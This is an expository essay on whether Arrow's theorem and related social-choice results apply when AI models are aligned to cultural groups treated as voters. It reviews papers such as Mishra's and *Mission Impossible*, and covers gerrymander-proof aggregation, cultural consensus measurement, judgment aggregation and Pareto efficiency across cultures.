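Mishra's conclusion that "there is no unique voting rule" for training a model while treating every annotator equally is less exact. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all of his conditions, not that several do. A rule can treat annotators equally, as the Borda count does, but it can't also meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Mishra does make clear, as many people miss, that the theorem concerns the difficulty of saying what the group prefers in the first place, rather than the familiar fact that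 some minority will always dislike the outcome.

Mishra also applies Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights, and concludes that no democratically trained model can respect everybody's private preferences. Mishra therefore recommends that developers publish their voting rules, for instance in the model cards that describe their models, or better still agree on one rule. Mishra also recommends that developers build models "narrowly aligned" with particular groups of users, and that policy encourage smaller developers to do this instead of pursuing one model for everybody.

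The case for disclosure doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, because it requires only that rules disagree, as they do in Mishra's example. The theorem doesn't fully support the case for narrow alignment, because it applies to a small group just as it does to the whole world if the group's members may rank three answers in any way. Splitting users into groups helps only to the extent that people within each group think alike. Still, Mishra's argument moves from individuals towards cultures when it recommends narrow alignment, because a developer who builds one model per group has begun to treat the group as a unit.

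### From impossibility to a choice of rules

Most of the work that followed took Arrow's theorem as a reason to choose an aggregation rule carefully. Conitzer and colleagues, who mention Mishra's application in a footnote, stress that the theorem prompted a large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions, and that theorists have since learned to combine many things besides rankings, including approvals, grades and probabilities.

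An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) argue in *Differential Voting* that the usual loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count, so developers who use it have adopted a voting rule even if they never thought about voting. They also designed loss functions that approximate Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win, and Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. A developer could then choose which of Arrow's conditions to give up instead of inheriting that choice from a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists other proposals for making the voting rule explicit, but cautions that some of the connections to social choice are still at the preprint stage and are not settled practice.

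Other researchers studied groups directly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a proof from 2024 that a single reward model cannot align equitably with diverse groups of evaluators. The 2024 work proposed learning a mixture of reward models and then making the worst-served group as well off as possible. This approach gives up the single pooled ranking but keeps a single policy.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, are more guarded about the connection. They call the way machine learning systems combine signals "mathematically analogous" to social choice. They also note that classical results usually concern the worst case, so they can rule out methods that do well on realistic data. If a developer faces a cycle on one question in a hundred, they may reasonably care more about how the method does on the other 99.

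### "Mission Impossible": cultural groups as voters

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) treat cultural groups as the voters and draw a stronger conclusion than Mishra's. They argue that universal moral alignment, a single policy that respects every group's moral judgements, is impossible in principle, and that neither more data nor larger models would help.

Their model has contexts, such as the message about the job abroad, and actions, such as the answers A, B and C. Each group g has a moral evaluation function M_g, which gives an action in a context the value 1 if the group finds it acceptable there and 0 if it doesn't. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every context. The policy is universally aligned in a context if every action it gives a nonzero probability there is acceptable to every group.

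Habib and colleagues describe the groups as voters and the actions as social alternatives, and they infer that alignment has the same pitfalls as voting. Yet Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to their model, because the theorem requires that groups be free to hold any ranking. A group that only sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ranks them on at most two levels, so it can hold only seven of the 13 possible rankings of three actions, the ones with ties. With rankings restricted in this way, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions. The number of groups that prefer A to B minus the number that prefer B to A always equals the number that accept A minus the number that accept B. Majority voting therefore ranks actions by how many groups accept them, so it can't produce a cycle.

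The paper's three propositions are separate from Arrow's theorem in any case, and each has to stand on its own.

Proposition 3.1 assumes that every group has a definite verdict on every action, and that at least two groups disagree about at least one action in some context. It also assumes that the model gives substantive responses, which the formal version defines as every action the policy might take being acceptable to at least one group. Habib and colleagues conclude from these assumptions that no single policy can align with all the groups.

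This doesn't follow, as an example with two actions shows. Suppose the assistant can only urge the person to move (A) or to stay (B). Culture 1 prefers A but accepts both, while culture 2 accepts only B. Both cultures have definite verdicts, and they disagree about A. Always answering B gives substantive advice that both cultures accept, so this policy is universally aligned even though all three assumptions hold.

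The proposition needs a stronger premise, that in some context no action is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues seem to mean this when they call the groups' judgements "irreconcilably disjoint", but their assumption about disagreement doesn't include it. With this premise, the proposition follows immediately from the definition of universal alignment. The interesting question is then how often such contexts occur, which has to be answered with surveys and experiments. Such contexts can arise even among fairly tolerant groups. Suppose that each of the three cultures accepts its two favourite answers: A and B for culture 1, B and C for culture 2, and C and A for culture 3. Any two cultures share an acceptable answer, but no answer is acceptable to all three.

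In Proposition 3.2, Habib and colleagues make the bolder claim that combining the groups' preferences can produce a policy that fails every group. They assume strict intolerance, meaning that there are as many actions as groups and each group accepts only its own action. Citing the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, they say that an algorithm that maximises fairness or social welfare will then choose every action with the same probability. With three cultures, the assistant would give each culture's preferred answer a third of the time, so every culture would see an answer it rejects two-thirds of the time.

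If welfare means the total of the groups' evaluations, the uniform policy is one of infinitely many that maximise it, and some of the others align fully with one group. Always answering A gives culture 1 a value of 1 and the others 0, for a total of 1. The uniform policy gives each culture one third, which also adds up to 1. Every other mixture of the three answers has the same total, because each answer's probability counts for exactly one culture. A different standard could favour the uniform policy. For example, a developer who wanted to make the worst-off culture as well off as possible would have to divide the probability equally, but adopting that standard is a choice about fairness that other developers could make differently.

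The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can't fill the gap. It establishes that if three or more options can win, any deterministic voting rule under which no voter ever gains by misreporting is a dictatorship. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also cites the extension to rules that use chance. To prevent gains from misreporting, such a rule must be a probability mixture of dictatorial rules and "duples", rules that never choose among more than two options. Picking one of the three cultures with equal chances and following its favourite is a rule of this type, and it yields the uniform policy here. But picking culture 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time also prevents any culture from gaining by misreporting.

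Ordinary preference training wouldn't necessarily produce the uniform policy either. If A, B and C all receive the same score, changing their probabilities doesn't raise the average score, and the penalty for departing from the earlier model keeps the probabilities where they were. A model that urged people to move 80% of the time before this stage would still do so afterward.

Proposition 3.3 replaces the verdicts of 0 and 1 with degrees. Each group gives its favourite action the value 1 and every other action some low value ε, its affinity for the other groups' favourites. It also has a floor τ, the lowest average value it will put up with. Under the uniform policy with N groups, each group's average is

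ε + (1 − ε)/N.

Each group's average falls below the floor τ once the number of groups N is greater than (1 − ε)/(τ − ε), where ε is the affinity. With an affinity of 0.1 and a floor of 0.5, the threshold is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Two groups each have an average of 0.55, so both are satisfied. With three groups the average drops to 0.4, and no group is satisfied. With ten it is 0.19.

This arithmetic is correct, and part of it holds more generally than the paper claims. A culture reaches the floor of 0.5 only if the assistant takes its favourite action at least 44.4% of the time, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444 is about 0.5. Three cultures would together need 133%, so no policy can satisfy all three. But only policies that spread the probability thinly fail all three at once. If the assistant alternates between A and B, cultures 1 and 2 average 0.55 and only culture 3, at 0.1, falls short.

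The argument depends mostly on the assumption that each group has a low opinion of every action except its own favourite. Suppose the assistant could also set out what the person would gain and lose by moving, without recommending anything, and that every culture valued this answer at 0.6. Always giving it would satisfy all three. Language models can write an enormous range of answers, so we have to check question by question whether a good compromise exists. Habib and colleagues go further and say that a single group with a sharp preference is enough to make universal alignment impossible, which is wrong if the other groups can accept what that group wants.

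*Mission Impossible* is a position paper, listed under a slightly shorter title on the website of ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The problems with its proofs don't undermine its recommendations. Habib and colleagues want benchmarks that test how a model behaves when no answer suits everyone, including whether it keeps overriding the same minority. They also want developers to collect lists of acceptable answers and vetoes as well as pairwise comparisons, because an annotator forced to choose between two answers can't indicate that both are fine or both are intolerable. Lists of acceptable answers are the kind of data for which majority voting escapes Arrow's theorem.

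### Applications, new theorems and analogies

These works rely on Arrow's theorem in different ways, which affects how much they prove. A writer can apply the theorem by showing that the new setting meets its premises, and the conclusion then follows. A writer can also change the premises and prove a new, similar theorem. Or a writer can only draw an analogy, which can suggest where problems might arise but can't prove that anything is impossible.

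*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, rather than Arrow's, with care. The paper turns every possible vote into a training problem, with one annotator for each voter, and treats the trained model's choice as the winner. If a training method gave annotators no reason to lie and still performed well enough, it would yield a voting rule that the theorem excludes. So with k annotators, any method that gives them no reason to lie falls short of the best policy by at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, which is two thirds for three annotators and 99% for a hundred.

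Mishra's argument is also an application of the theorem, with annotators who submit full rankings as the voters. Neither paper treats cultures as voters. Applying Arrow's theorem to cultures would require showing that cultures have rankings of the right kind, and that those rankings can vary enough for the proof to work.

The voters in Muandet's *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) are closer to groups. They are "environments", meaning sources of data such as hospitals, individuals or demographic groups, and the options are the models that an algorithm could learn. An environment prefers the model that makes smaller errors on its data. Muandet proves that with three or more environments, an algorithm that meets counterparts of Arrow's conditions can only minimise the error in one environment and ignore the rest. One of the conditions forbids comparing the sizes of errors in different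 environments. Developers routinely make that comparison when they average errors across groups, so the result doesn't apply to them unless they have reason to think the errors aren't comparable. Muandet calls this lack of comparability one of the main obstacles to learning from diverse data.

Mishra's model doesn't account for the fact that each annotator sees only a few answers to a few prompts. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, extends the theory to cover this. In Qiu's model, a large population has opinions on many issues, and the mechanism receives only a random sample of them. Each entry in the sample is one person's ranking of the outcomes of one issue. From this sample, the mechanism has to produce a ranking for every issue, and it can choose only among certain candidates, such as the policies that a language model can carry out.

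When every issue has two outcomes, Qiu finds that majority voting over a large enough sample comes close to the candidate that agrees with the most people on average. A more flexible set of candidates requires a larger sample. In the running example, each pair of answers can count as one issue. Following the majority on all three pairs would agree with two thirds of the cultures on each pair, but it would create a cycle, which a reward model's scores can't represent. Among the rankings that scores can represent, the cultures' own three are the best, and each agrees with five ninths of the cultures' opinions on average.

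With three or more outcomes per issue, the impossibility returns. If any combination of rankings is a permitted candidate, no mechanism satisfies probabilistic versions of Pareto efficiency and independence together with a condition on how its results converge. Under a second theorem, which covers limited sets of candidates, a cyclic structure among the permitted rankings is, in a precise sense, both sufficient and necessary for the impossibility. Arrow's setting always has this structure, so his theorem is a special case. Qiu's results are therefore new theorems, and they raise the question of whether the policies a given model can learn have this structure, which can't be determined from Arrow's original theorem. Qiu's voters are again individual people.

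Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, use Arrow's theorem as an analogy. They argue that humanity has no coherent set of interests for an AI system to serve, and write that Arrow's theorem "formally captured" the conflict between groups. Their example is an AI system that enriches the top 0.01% of wealth holders while worsening pollution and the exploitation of workers. But they specify no voters, options or rule, and the conflict in their example could arise with just two options, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. They also treat the reduction of suffering as a minimal basis for morality across cultures. If so, a judgement about humanity's interests could consider how much people suffer, which Arrow's framework excludes.

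## Whether a culture can be treated as a single voter

Each of Arrow's voters has one complete and transitive ranking of the options. A person can write down such a ranking, but someone has to construct a culture's ranking from what its members say or do. Arrow's theorem applies to cultures only if this produces a complete and transitive ranking for each one, and how much the result matters depends on how well those rankings represent the cultures' members.

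### Whose views count and how to measure them

Arrow's theorem concerns only the last of three decisions that Baum distinguished in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which is how to combine people's views. Developers first have to decide whose views count (standing) and how to find out what those views are (measurement). They can't leave these decisions to the process itself, because its result would depend on how they had set it up. Baum compares this with the history of voting rights, in which women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

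Developers have to choose which cultures get a vote and who counts as a member of each. Emigrants from culture 2 know what it is like to leave their parents and may well rank A higher than the people who stayed do, so including them could change the culture's ranking. Excluding everyone under 15 would leave out about a quarter of humanity, even though the question is what children owe their parents. If developers don't decide, the most active users may have most of the influence. Baum gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it and soon repeated obscenities that a vocal minority had taught it.

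Measuring the same people's values in different ways can also give different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6% (valuing the future more than the present) to infinity (not valuing it at all). Much of this variation seems to come from the methods. Similarly, an environmentalist who likes to drive fast would give a self-driving car one instruction through her driving record and another through a questionnaire. Members of culture 2 might say in a survey that children should stay near their parents, while many of them move away from their own. Some writers would rather measure what people would value after careful reflection. Developers would then have to choose how people reflect, for instance alone or in groups, and when they stop.

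These difficulties aren't unique to cultures, since every vote needs an electorate and a ballot. But individual voters can check their own ballots, and when a developer records the ranking BCA for culture 2, no single person can confirm it.

### Majority cycles inside a culture

Developers must then combine the members' rankings into a single ranking for the culture, which is the problem Arrow's theorem is about. Suppose a third of culture 1's members rank the answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Majority voting produces a cycle, as it did among the three cultures, so it gives culture 1 no ranking to contribute.

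A developer could avoid this by using a rule that always produces a ranking. The Borda count would tie all three answers, which is a valid ranking because Arrow allows voters to be indifferent. But this treats a deeply divided culture as if its members didn't care. Cultures 2 and 3 would then decide the outcome, although everyone in culture 1 has a definite favourite. A culture's first choice can also depend on the rule used within it. If a culture consisted of the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example, any of the three answers could come first, depending on the rule.

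Cycles within a culture are plausibly rare, because its members resemble one another more than strangers do. If their rankings are single-peaked, an odd number of members can't produce a cycle. But the resemblance is an empirical claim and may not hold for every question. For instance, Hess and colleagues found that women and men of the same country differed on the duty to care for parents.

Voting in two stages doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either. If the rule inside each culture and the rule among the cultures both meet Arrow's first four conditions, then one culture is a dictator over the others, and one person is a dictator inside that culture. Whenever this person strictly prefers one answer to another, the culture's ranking and the final ranking both place that answer higher, so this person is a dictator over the whole population.

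### How grouping changes the result

Grouping people by culture can change the outcome even when there are only two options and every culture has a clear majority. Suppose nine people, three from each of three cultures, are choosing between X, which urges a person to move, and Y, which urges the person to stay.

| Culture | Members for X | Members for Y | The culture's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | X |
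| 2 | 2 | 1 | X |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Y |
| Total | 4 | 5 | X by 2 to 1 |

The cultures choose X by two to one, while the people choose Y by five to four. A culture's single vote does not reflect the size of its majority, so a narrow win in culture 1 cancels out a unanimous preference in culture 3.

The result also depends on how people are grouped, even when nobody's opinion changes. These nine people can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways. X wins in 60 of them, because three of Y's five supporters share a group and the other two are outnumbered in separate groups. Y wins in the other 220.

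Baum warns of this effect and compares it to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. The same effect allows a candidate to win the most votes in a US presidential election and still lose, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Yet people sometimes group voters on purpose. The compromise of 1787 gave every American state two senators to protect the smaller states, and Baum notes that a strict rule of one person, one vote can let a majority override minorities. A developer might similarly give a culture of two million people the same weight as one of two hundred million. That is defensible, but it makes the boundaries even more important, because members of the larger culture would have four votes instead of one if it were counted as four regional cultures.

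### Why better rules don't remove the problem

One might hope for a rule under which the boundaries make no difference. In 2008 the economist Christopher Chambers proposed a precise test for this, called representative consistency. It compares two procedures:

- Apply the rule to everyone's rankings at once.
- Divide the people into groups and apply the rule inside each group. Then replace every member's ranking with the ranking of their group, and apply the rule to the whole population again.

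A rule passes if both procedures give the same result for every profile and every division into groups. Larger groups carry more weight in the second procedure because every member receives a copy of the group's ranking. Majority voting fails in the nine-person example, where copying turns four votes for X into six. The Borda count also fails because it agrees with majority voting when there are only two options.

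*The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* proves that with four or more options, no rule that works for groups of every size passes this test and also satisfies weak Pareto efficiency, anonymity and neutrality. In the version for three or more options, voters also rank lotteries, such as an even chance of A or C, which gives some information that Arrow's rankings lack about how much they prefer one option to another. Neither version assumes independence, so giving up that condition, as the Borda count does, doesn't avoid the impossibility.

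The proof for rankings relies on an earlier theorem by Chambers. If a rule passes the test, treats all people alike and adopts any ranking that everybody shares, its result depends only on which rankings occur in the group, not on how many people hold each one. One can also combine the rankings two at a time, in any order, and always reach the same result.

Now take three people who rank four options ABCD, CDAB and BADC. The rankings of the second and third person are exact opposites. Suppose for the moment that opposite rankings always combine into a complete tie, and compare two orders of combination:

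- Start with the second and third person, whose rankings produce a complete tie. Adding ABCD changes nothing. A complete tie is also what ABCD and its opposite, DCBA, produce, and a second copy of ABCD makes no difference. The final result is a complete tie.
- Start with the first and second person. Swapping A with C and B with D turns each of their rankings into the other, so neutrality requires A to tie with C, and B with D. Both people prefer A to B, so A and C come out above B and D. The third person also prefers A to D, so by Pareto efficiency the final result puts A above D.

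These results contradict each other, so opposite rankings can't always combine into a complete tie. If ABCD and DCBA don't, neutrality requires that either A and D tie above B and C, or B and C tie above A and D. Both cases lead to similar contradictions, though the arguments are longer.

With three options, exactly two rules satisfy all four conditions, and neither is attractive. One puts every option that anyone ranks first into a tie at the top, then repeats this with the remaining options. If 999 people rank the options ABC and one person ranks them CBA, this rule ties A and C for first place and puts B last, although 999 people prefer B to C. The other rule works the same way from the bottom up.

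A rule can pass the test with any number of options if it gives up one of the other conditions, but the paper's examples are hardly better. A developer could put all people in a fixed order of seniority and copy the ranking of the most senior person in the group. Or the developer could list rankings in order of priority and adopt the first one that anyone in the group holds.

Any rule that a developer would seriously consider is therefore sensitive to cultural boundaries in at least some cases. Dividing the same people by nationality, religion or generation may produce different results, so the developer needs to justify the choice of division. The theorem doesn't show how often the results differ. Its standard is also very high, because the result must be the same under every division, including arbitrary ones. A developer might be satisfied if a handful of plausible divisions agreed, and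 could check this by running the aggregation under each.

Instead of a single ranking, a developer could also collect from each culture the total Borda points that its members gave to each answer. Adding up these totals would give the same result however the boundaries between cultures were drawn. But the voters would then be individual people again, and cultures would be used only to subtotal their votes.

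### Measuring agreement within a culture

So far the difficulty has been in combining the members' rankings. The members may also have too little in common for any single set of answers to represent them. Anthropologists investigate this with cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced in 1986. It estimates a group's shared answers from survey responses, without assuming in advance what those answers are. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) apply it to the World Values Survey in *Carefully Considering Culture*.

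They first compute how closely each pair of respondents' answers correlate across a set of questions. They then look for the single underlying pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. This yields three measures:

- The share of the agreement that the pattern explains. If three respondents agree perfectly, it is 100%. If their answers are unrelated, it is only a third.
- A "cultural competence" score for each respondent, which measures how closely that person follows the pattern.
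- A consensus answer to each question. This is the average of the respondents' answers, with more weight for those who have higher competence scores.

Pothugunta and Lalor studied 12 subject areas in ten countries. Five have low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five have high ethnic diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They also had ten language models answer the same questions as members of each country's population, using six differently worded prompts, and compared the models' consensus with the people's.

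On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on 88% of questions in the less diverse countries and 80% in the more diverse ones, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but they matched the human consensus on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, the models agreed with one another much less than people did and matched the human consensus on only 36% of questions.

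Developers who used models as stand-ins for cultures would therefore often get voters that look more united than the people they represent. The results are weaker evidence of how united those people are, because the main comparisons are between models and humans. They do suggest that whether a culture can be treated as a single voter depends on the subject. For example, a culture might have a usable consensus on corruption but none on what a chatbot should say about ageing parents.

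Competence scores make sense when a group shares knowledge that some members have mastered better than others, such as the proper order of a wedding ceremony. They are less suited to values, because a member who disagrees with the majority on a moral question isn't less competent but still receives less weight. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high score means closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge.

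Their formulas also have trouble with polarisation. Suppose half of a culture's members answer every question in exactly the opposite way to the other half. A single pattern then explains all the correlations, since one half follows it and the other half reverses it. The competence formula doesn't distinguish following from reversing, so everybody gets the top score, and the consensus answer lies at a midpoint that nobody chose. Real surveys are unlikely to be this extreme, but a high share of explained agreement doesn't by itself prove that a culture has one set of values.

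### Values that resist ranking

Even if all members of a culture agreed, the culture might still lack a complete ranking, because some of its values may have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) bases this objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty are often incommensurable. On this view, there is no scale for weighing loyalty to one's parents against the freedom to live one's own life, and more information wouldn't reveal one. Any ranking of the two would then misrepresent the culture by inventing a comparison.

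Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. Suppose members of culture 2 can't rank two answers, one that urges the person to stay and one that gives no advice. If they were indifferent, a small improvement to one answer, such as a kind word about the parents, would make it the better one. If they still can't rank the two answers after the improvement, they weren't indifferent. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument.

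Berlin's claim is about values, though, while Arrow's voters rank options. A person may be unable to say whether loyalty generally matters more than freedom and still be sure that the assistant should keep quiet in this case. Incommensurable values make incomplete rankings more likely, but any particular ranking may still be complete.

A related objection is that the same answer can mean different things in different settings. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz gave the example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same eyelid movement, although only the wink is a message. He called an account that captures such meanings a "thick description". *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) uses Geertz's idea to criticise developers who reduce cultures to nationalities, lists of facts or survey scores. The paper compares culture to a fractal, which shows new detail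 at every scale, and concludes that cultural alignment is meaningful only in individual interactions, when an answer fits the asker's context and intent.

They don't discuss rankings, but their argument gives reason to doubt that a culture has one fixed ranking. "Urge the person to stay" may be a welcome reminder to an only child whose mother is ill, and an insult to a daughter whose brothers have already left without criticism. If culture 2 ranks B first in one case and last in the other, BCA is not its general ranking of the three answers.

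Defining the options more precisely would partly meet this objection. Arrow's theorem can be applied to each situation separately, with its own profile of rankings, so a culture can rank the answers differently from one situation to the next. But a developer would then need a ranking for every culture in every relevant situation, which broad survey questions can't supply. The field has paid little attention to such difficulties. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

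### What happens without complete rankings

If cultures' rankings are incomplete, Arrow's theorem as he stated it doesn't apply to them. It may then seem natural to let the group ranking be incomplete too, and many theorists think this is reasonable even when the individual rankings are complete. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. They argue that completeness is even harder to defend for groups than for individuals.

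Dropping the requirement that the group ranking be complete doesn't gain much, however. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept Arrow's other conditions, including complete individual rankings, and required the group ranking only to be transitive. The result is again an oligarchy, like those Gibbard found when only strict preferences had to be transitive. But when two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences over a pair, the group now leaves it unranked instead of tied. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, showed that when voters' own rankings may also be incomplete, oligarchies are the only rules that satisfy close counterparts of Pareto efficiency and independence.

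The proof of Arrow's theorem requires the group ranking to be complete. It splits a decisive group in two and uses the fact that the ranking must place either A above C or C at least level with A. If the ranking can be incomplete, A and C may be unranked relative to each other, so neither part of the group has to be decisive.

Grossi's point still holds, however: the voters shared by any two decisive groups also form a decisive group. Suppose cultures 1 and 2 are together decisive, and so are cultures 2 and 3. Let culture 1 rank the answers CAB, culture 2 ABC and culture 3 BCA. Cultures 1 and 2 put A above B in the result, cultures 2 and 3 put B above C, and transitivity puts A above C. Only culture 2 prefers A to C, so it has overruled the other two and is decisive by itself. The voters who belong to every decisive group are the oligarchs. Each has a veto, because no group can win without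 all of them.

If the three cultures with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are all oligarchs, they disagree about every pair of options, so the group ranks no option above another. Duddy and Piggins quote Gibbard, who thought that a small oligarchy was undemocratic and that a large one was "likely to be paralyzed".

An assistant has to respond even if the ranking is empty. Spizzirri argues that systems that keep several values separate, instead of combining them into one score, postpone the comparison until they have to act, and then need a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. Endriss and Grandi give a simple proof of a related theorem. If every ranking, including the group's, must contain an option that is at least as good as all the others or one that is at least as bad, the only rules left are dictatorships. They add that a much weaker requirement, that every ranking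 compare at least one pair of options, would have the same effect. A developer could instead choose any answer that no other answer beats, but when the group ranking is empty, A, B and C all qualify.

Duddy and Piggins propose a milder form of incompleteness, in which a group can prefer one option to another to some degree. Under their proportional rule, the degree is the share of voters who have that preference. A single dissenter can keep the degree below 100% but can't reduce it to zero, so everyone has a weak veto and nobody can block a decision alone. The three cultures, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each to a degree of two thirds. This describes the disagreement well, but a developer still can't tell from it which answer to use.

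### Norms as connected judgments

Rankings also leave out the reasons behind them. A culture's norms are judgments about what is true or right, and accepting some of them commits people to others. Judgment aggregation studies how a group can combine such connected judgments, and it has its own impossibility theorems.

Suppose all three cultures agree that the assistant should urge the person to stay if and only if two statements are true: adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and an assistant should hold people to their duties. Culture 1 rejects the first statement. Culture 2 accepts both. Culture 3 accepts the first but thinks the family, not a machine, should remind people of this duty.

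| | Children have a duty to care for their parents | An assistant should hold people to their duties | The assistant should urge the person to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Culture 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Culture 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every culture is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The assistant urges the person to stay if the developer has the cultures vote on the premises and then draws the conclusion, but not if they vote on the conclusion directly. A company that uses public input to write general rules for its models could face this choice whenever people vote on both principles and particular answers.

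The dilemma also arises under rules other than majority voting. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, for connected statements like these, no rule can accept every combination of consistent judgments, treat all voters alike, apply the same standard to every statement and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments. Later theorems by Franz Dietrich and List, and by Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, are closer to Arrow's and show that if the statements are connected closely enough, any rule that respects unanimity and decides each statement separately must be a dictatorship.

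Arrow's problem of combining preferences is a special case of combining judgments. "A is better than B" is a statement that a voter can accept or reject, and transitivity requires a voter who accepts both it and "B is better than C" to accept "A is better than C". A majority cycle is a set of statements that each have majority support but can't all be true. Endriss and Grandi describe their own framework as more general than combining preferences and less general than combining judgments. So replacing each culture's ranking with a list of its norms would represent the culture more fully, but would not avoid the impossibility.

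As with rankings, a developer can restore consistency by leaving some questions undecided. Suppose the group adopts a judgment only if more than two thirds of the cultures share it. If both premises and the rejection of the conclusion all passed this threshold, fewer than a third of the cultures would dissent from each, so at least one culture would hold all three judgments. This is impossible because every culture is consistent, so the supermajority rule never produces the contradiction in the table. But each majority there is exactly two thirds, so the group would adopt none of these judgments, and the developer would still have to decide what the assistant should say.

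## Pareto efficiency and non-dictatorship among cultures

If each culture has a single ranking, Arrow's theorem applies to cultures, but it matters to a developer only if its conditions are worth meeting. Pareto efficiency and non-dictatorship are hard to reject when each voter is one person. Pareto efficiency becomes a much stronger requirement when each voter represents millions of people. Non-dictatorship still excludes much less than its name suggests.

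### The case for following unanimous cultures

If every culture prefers one answer to another, an assistant that gives the less preferred answer goes against all of their preferences. Suppose the assistant could also reply to the message about the job abroad by mocking the person for asking. All three cultures rank this reply below A, B and C, so a developer couldn't defend choosing it by pointing to any culture's values. The developer can rule it out without making any culture worse off or deciding how much weight each culture deserves.

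Bachmann and colleagues adapt the condition to systems that give answers instead of rankings. In their version, a system should not produce an output if another available output is at least as good for every stakeholder and strictly better for at least one. They note that this does not require fairness, because an output that is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everyone else can pass. In the running example, A, B and C all pass, since each is some culture's favourite. Preference training doesn't guarantee Pareto efficiency, because some reward models can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Sen's theorem shows that Pareto efficiency can also conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves.

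### When cultures agree but people don't

Suppose someone asks the assistant for help planning a religious fast that only a minority keeps. Answer X helps with the plan, and answer Y tries to talk the person out of fasting. In each of the three cultures, 60% of people prefer Y and 40% prefer X.

Suppose most members of each of three cultures prefer Y to X, but 40% of all individuals prefer X. If each culture votes with its majority, all three vote for Y, and Pareto efficiency requires the group to rank Y above X. If the individuals vote themselves, the condition doesn't apply, because they aren't unanimous. Counting cultures as the voters therefore makes the choice of Y look unanimous even though 40% of people disagree with it.

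The Pareto condition applies to more choices when it requires agreement among cultures rather than among people. If everybody prefers x to y, then so does every culture, as long as each culture's ranking respects unanimity among its members. But every culture can prefer x to y even when some people don't. If each culture ranks options by majority vote, a bare majority in each is enough, so the condition becomes a kind of majority rule. A developer can then no longer defend it by saying that it leaves nobody worse off.

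The result can be even stranger if the cultures use another rule internally, such as the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people in every culture rank the answers about moving abroad A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. For every 100 people, the Borda count gives B 140 points and A 120, so every culture ranks B above A. Pareto efficiency then requires the combined ranking to put B above A, although most people in every culture prefer A to B.

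The result also depends on how cultural boundaries are drawn. If each culture in the fasting example has 100 members, then 120 people prefer X. Redrawing the boundaries so that 100 of them make up one culture ends the unanimity. A minority spread evenly across cultures is in the worst position, because no culture's vote reflects its preference.

A developer could guard against this by counting a culture as preferring an answer only if, say, 90% of its members do. No culture would then count as having a preference about the fast, and the developer would have to settle the question on other grounds.

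### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Voters can also agree because some of them are mistaken. Suppose the assistant has a fourth answer, D, which suggests trying the job for a year. Cultures 1 and 3 prefer D to B because they believe nearly everyone who tries living abroad stays there. Culture 2 also prefers D to B, but because it believes nearly everyone who tries it comes home for good, while people who are told to stay keep wanting to leave. All three cultures prefer D to B, but their beliefs can't all be true. If reliable figures showed that most people stay abroad, culture 2 would no longer want the assistant to suggest the trial year.

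The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. A well-known example, from a 2004 paper by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, is a duel that both men want to fight because each is confident of winning. The objection is that a group has little reason to act on such agreement, because the agreement would disappear if the voters shared the same information.

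Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler responded by narrowing the condition so that unanimous preferences bind the group only when everyone agrees on how likely the relevant outcomes are. The condition then no longer applies to the trial year, but it still rules out the mocking reply. Agreement for different reasons is not a problem in itself. Culture 1 may dislike mockery because it insults the person, and culture 2 because it insults the parents, and both may be right.

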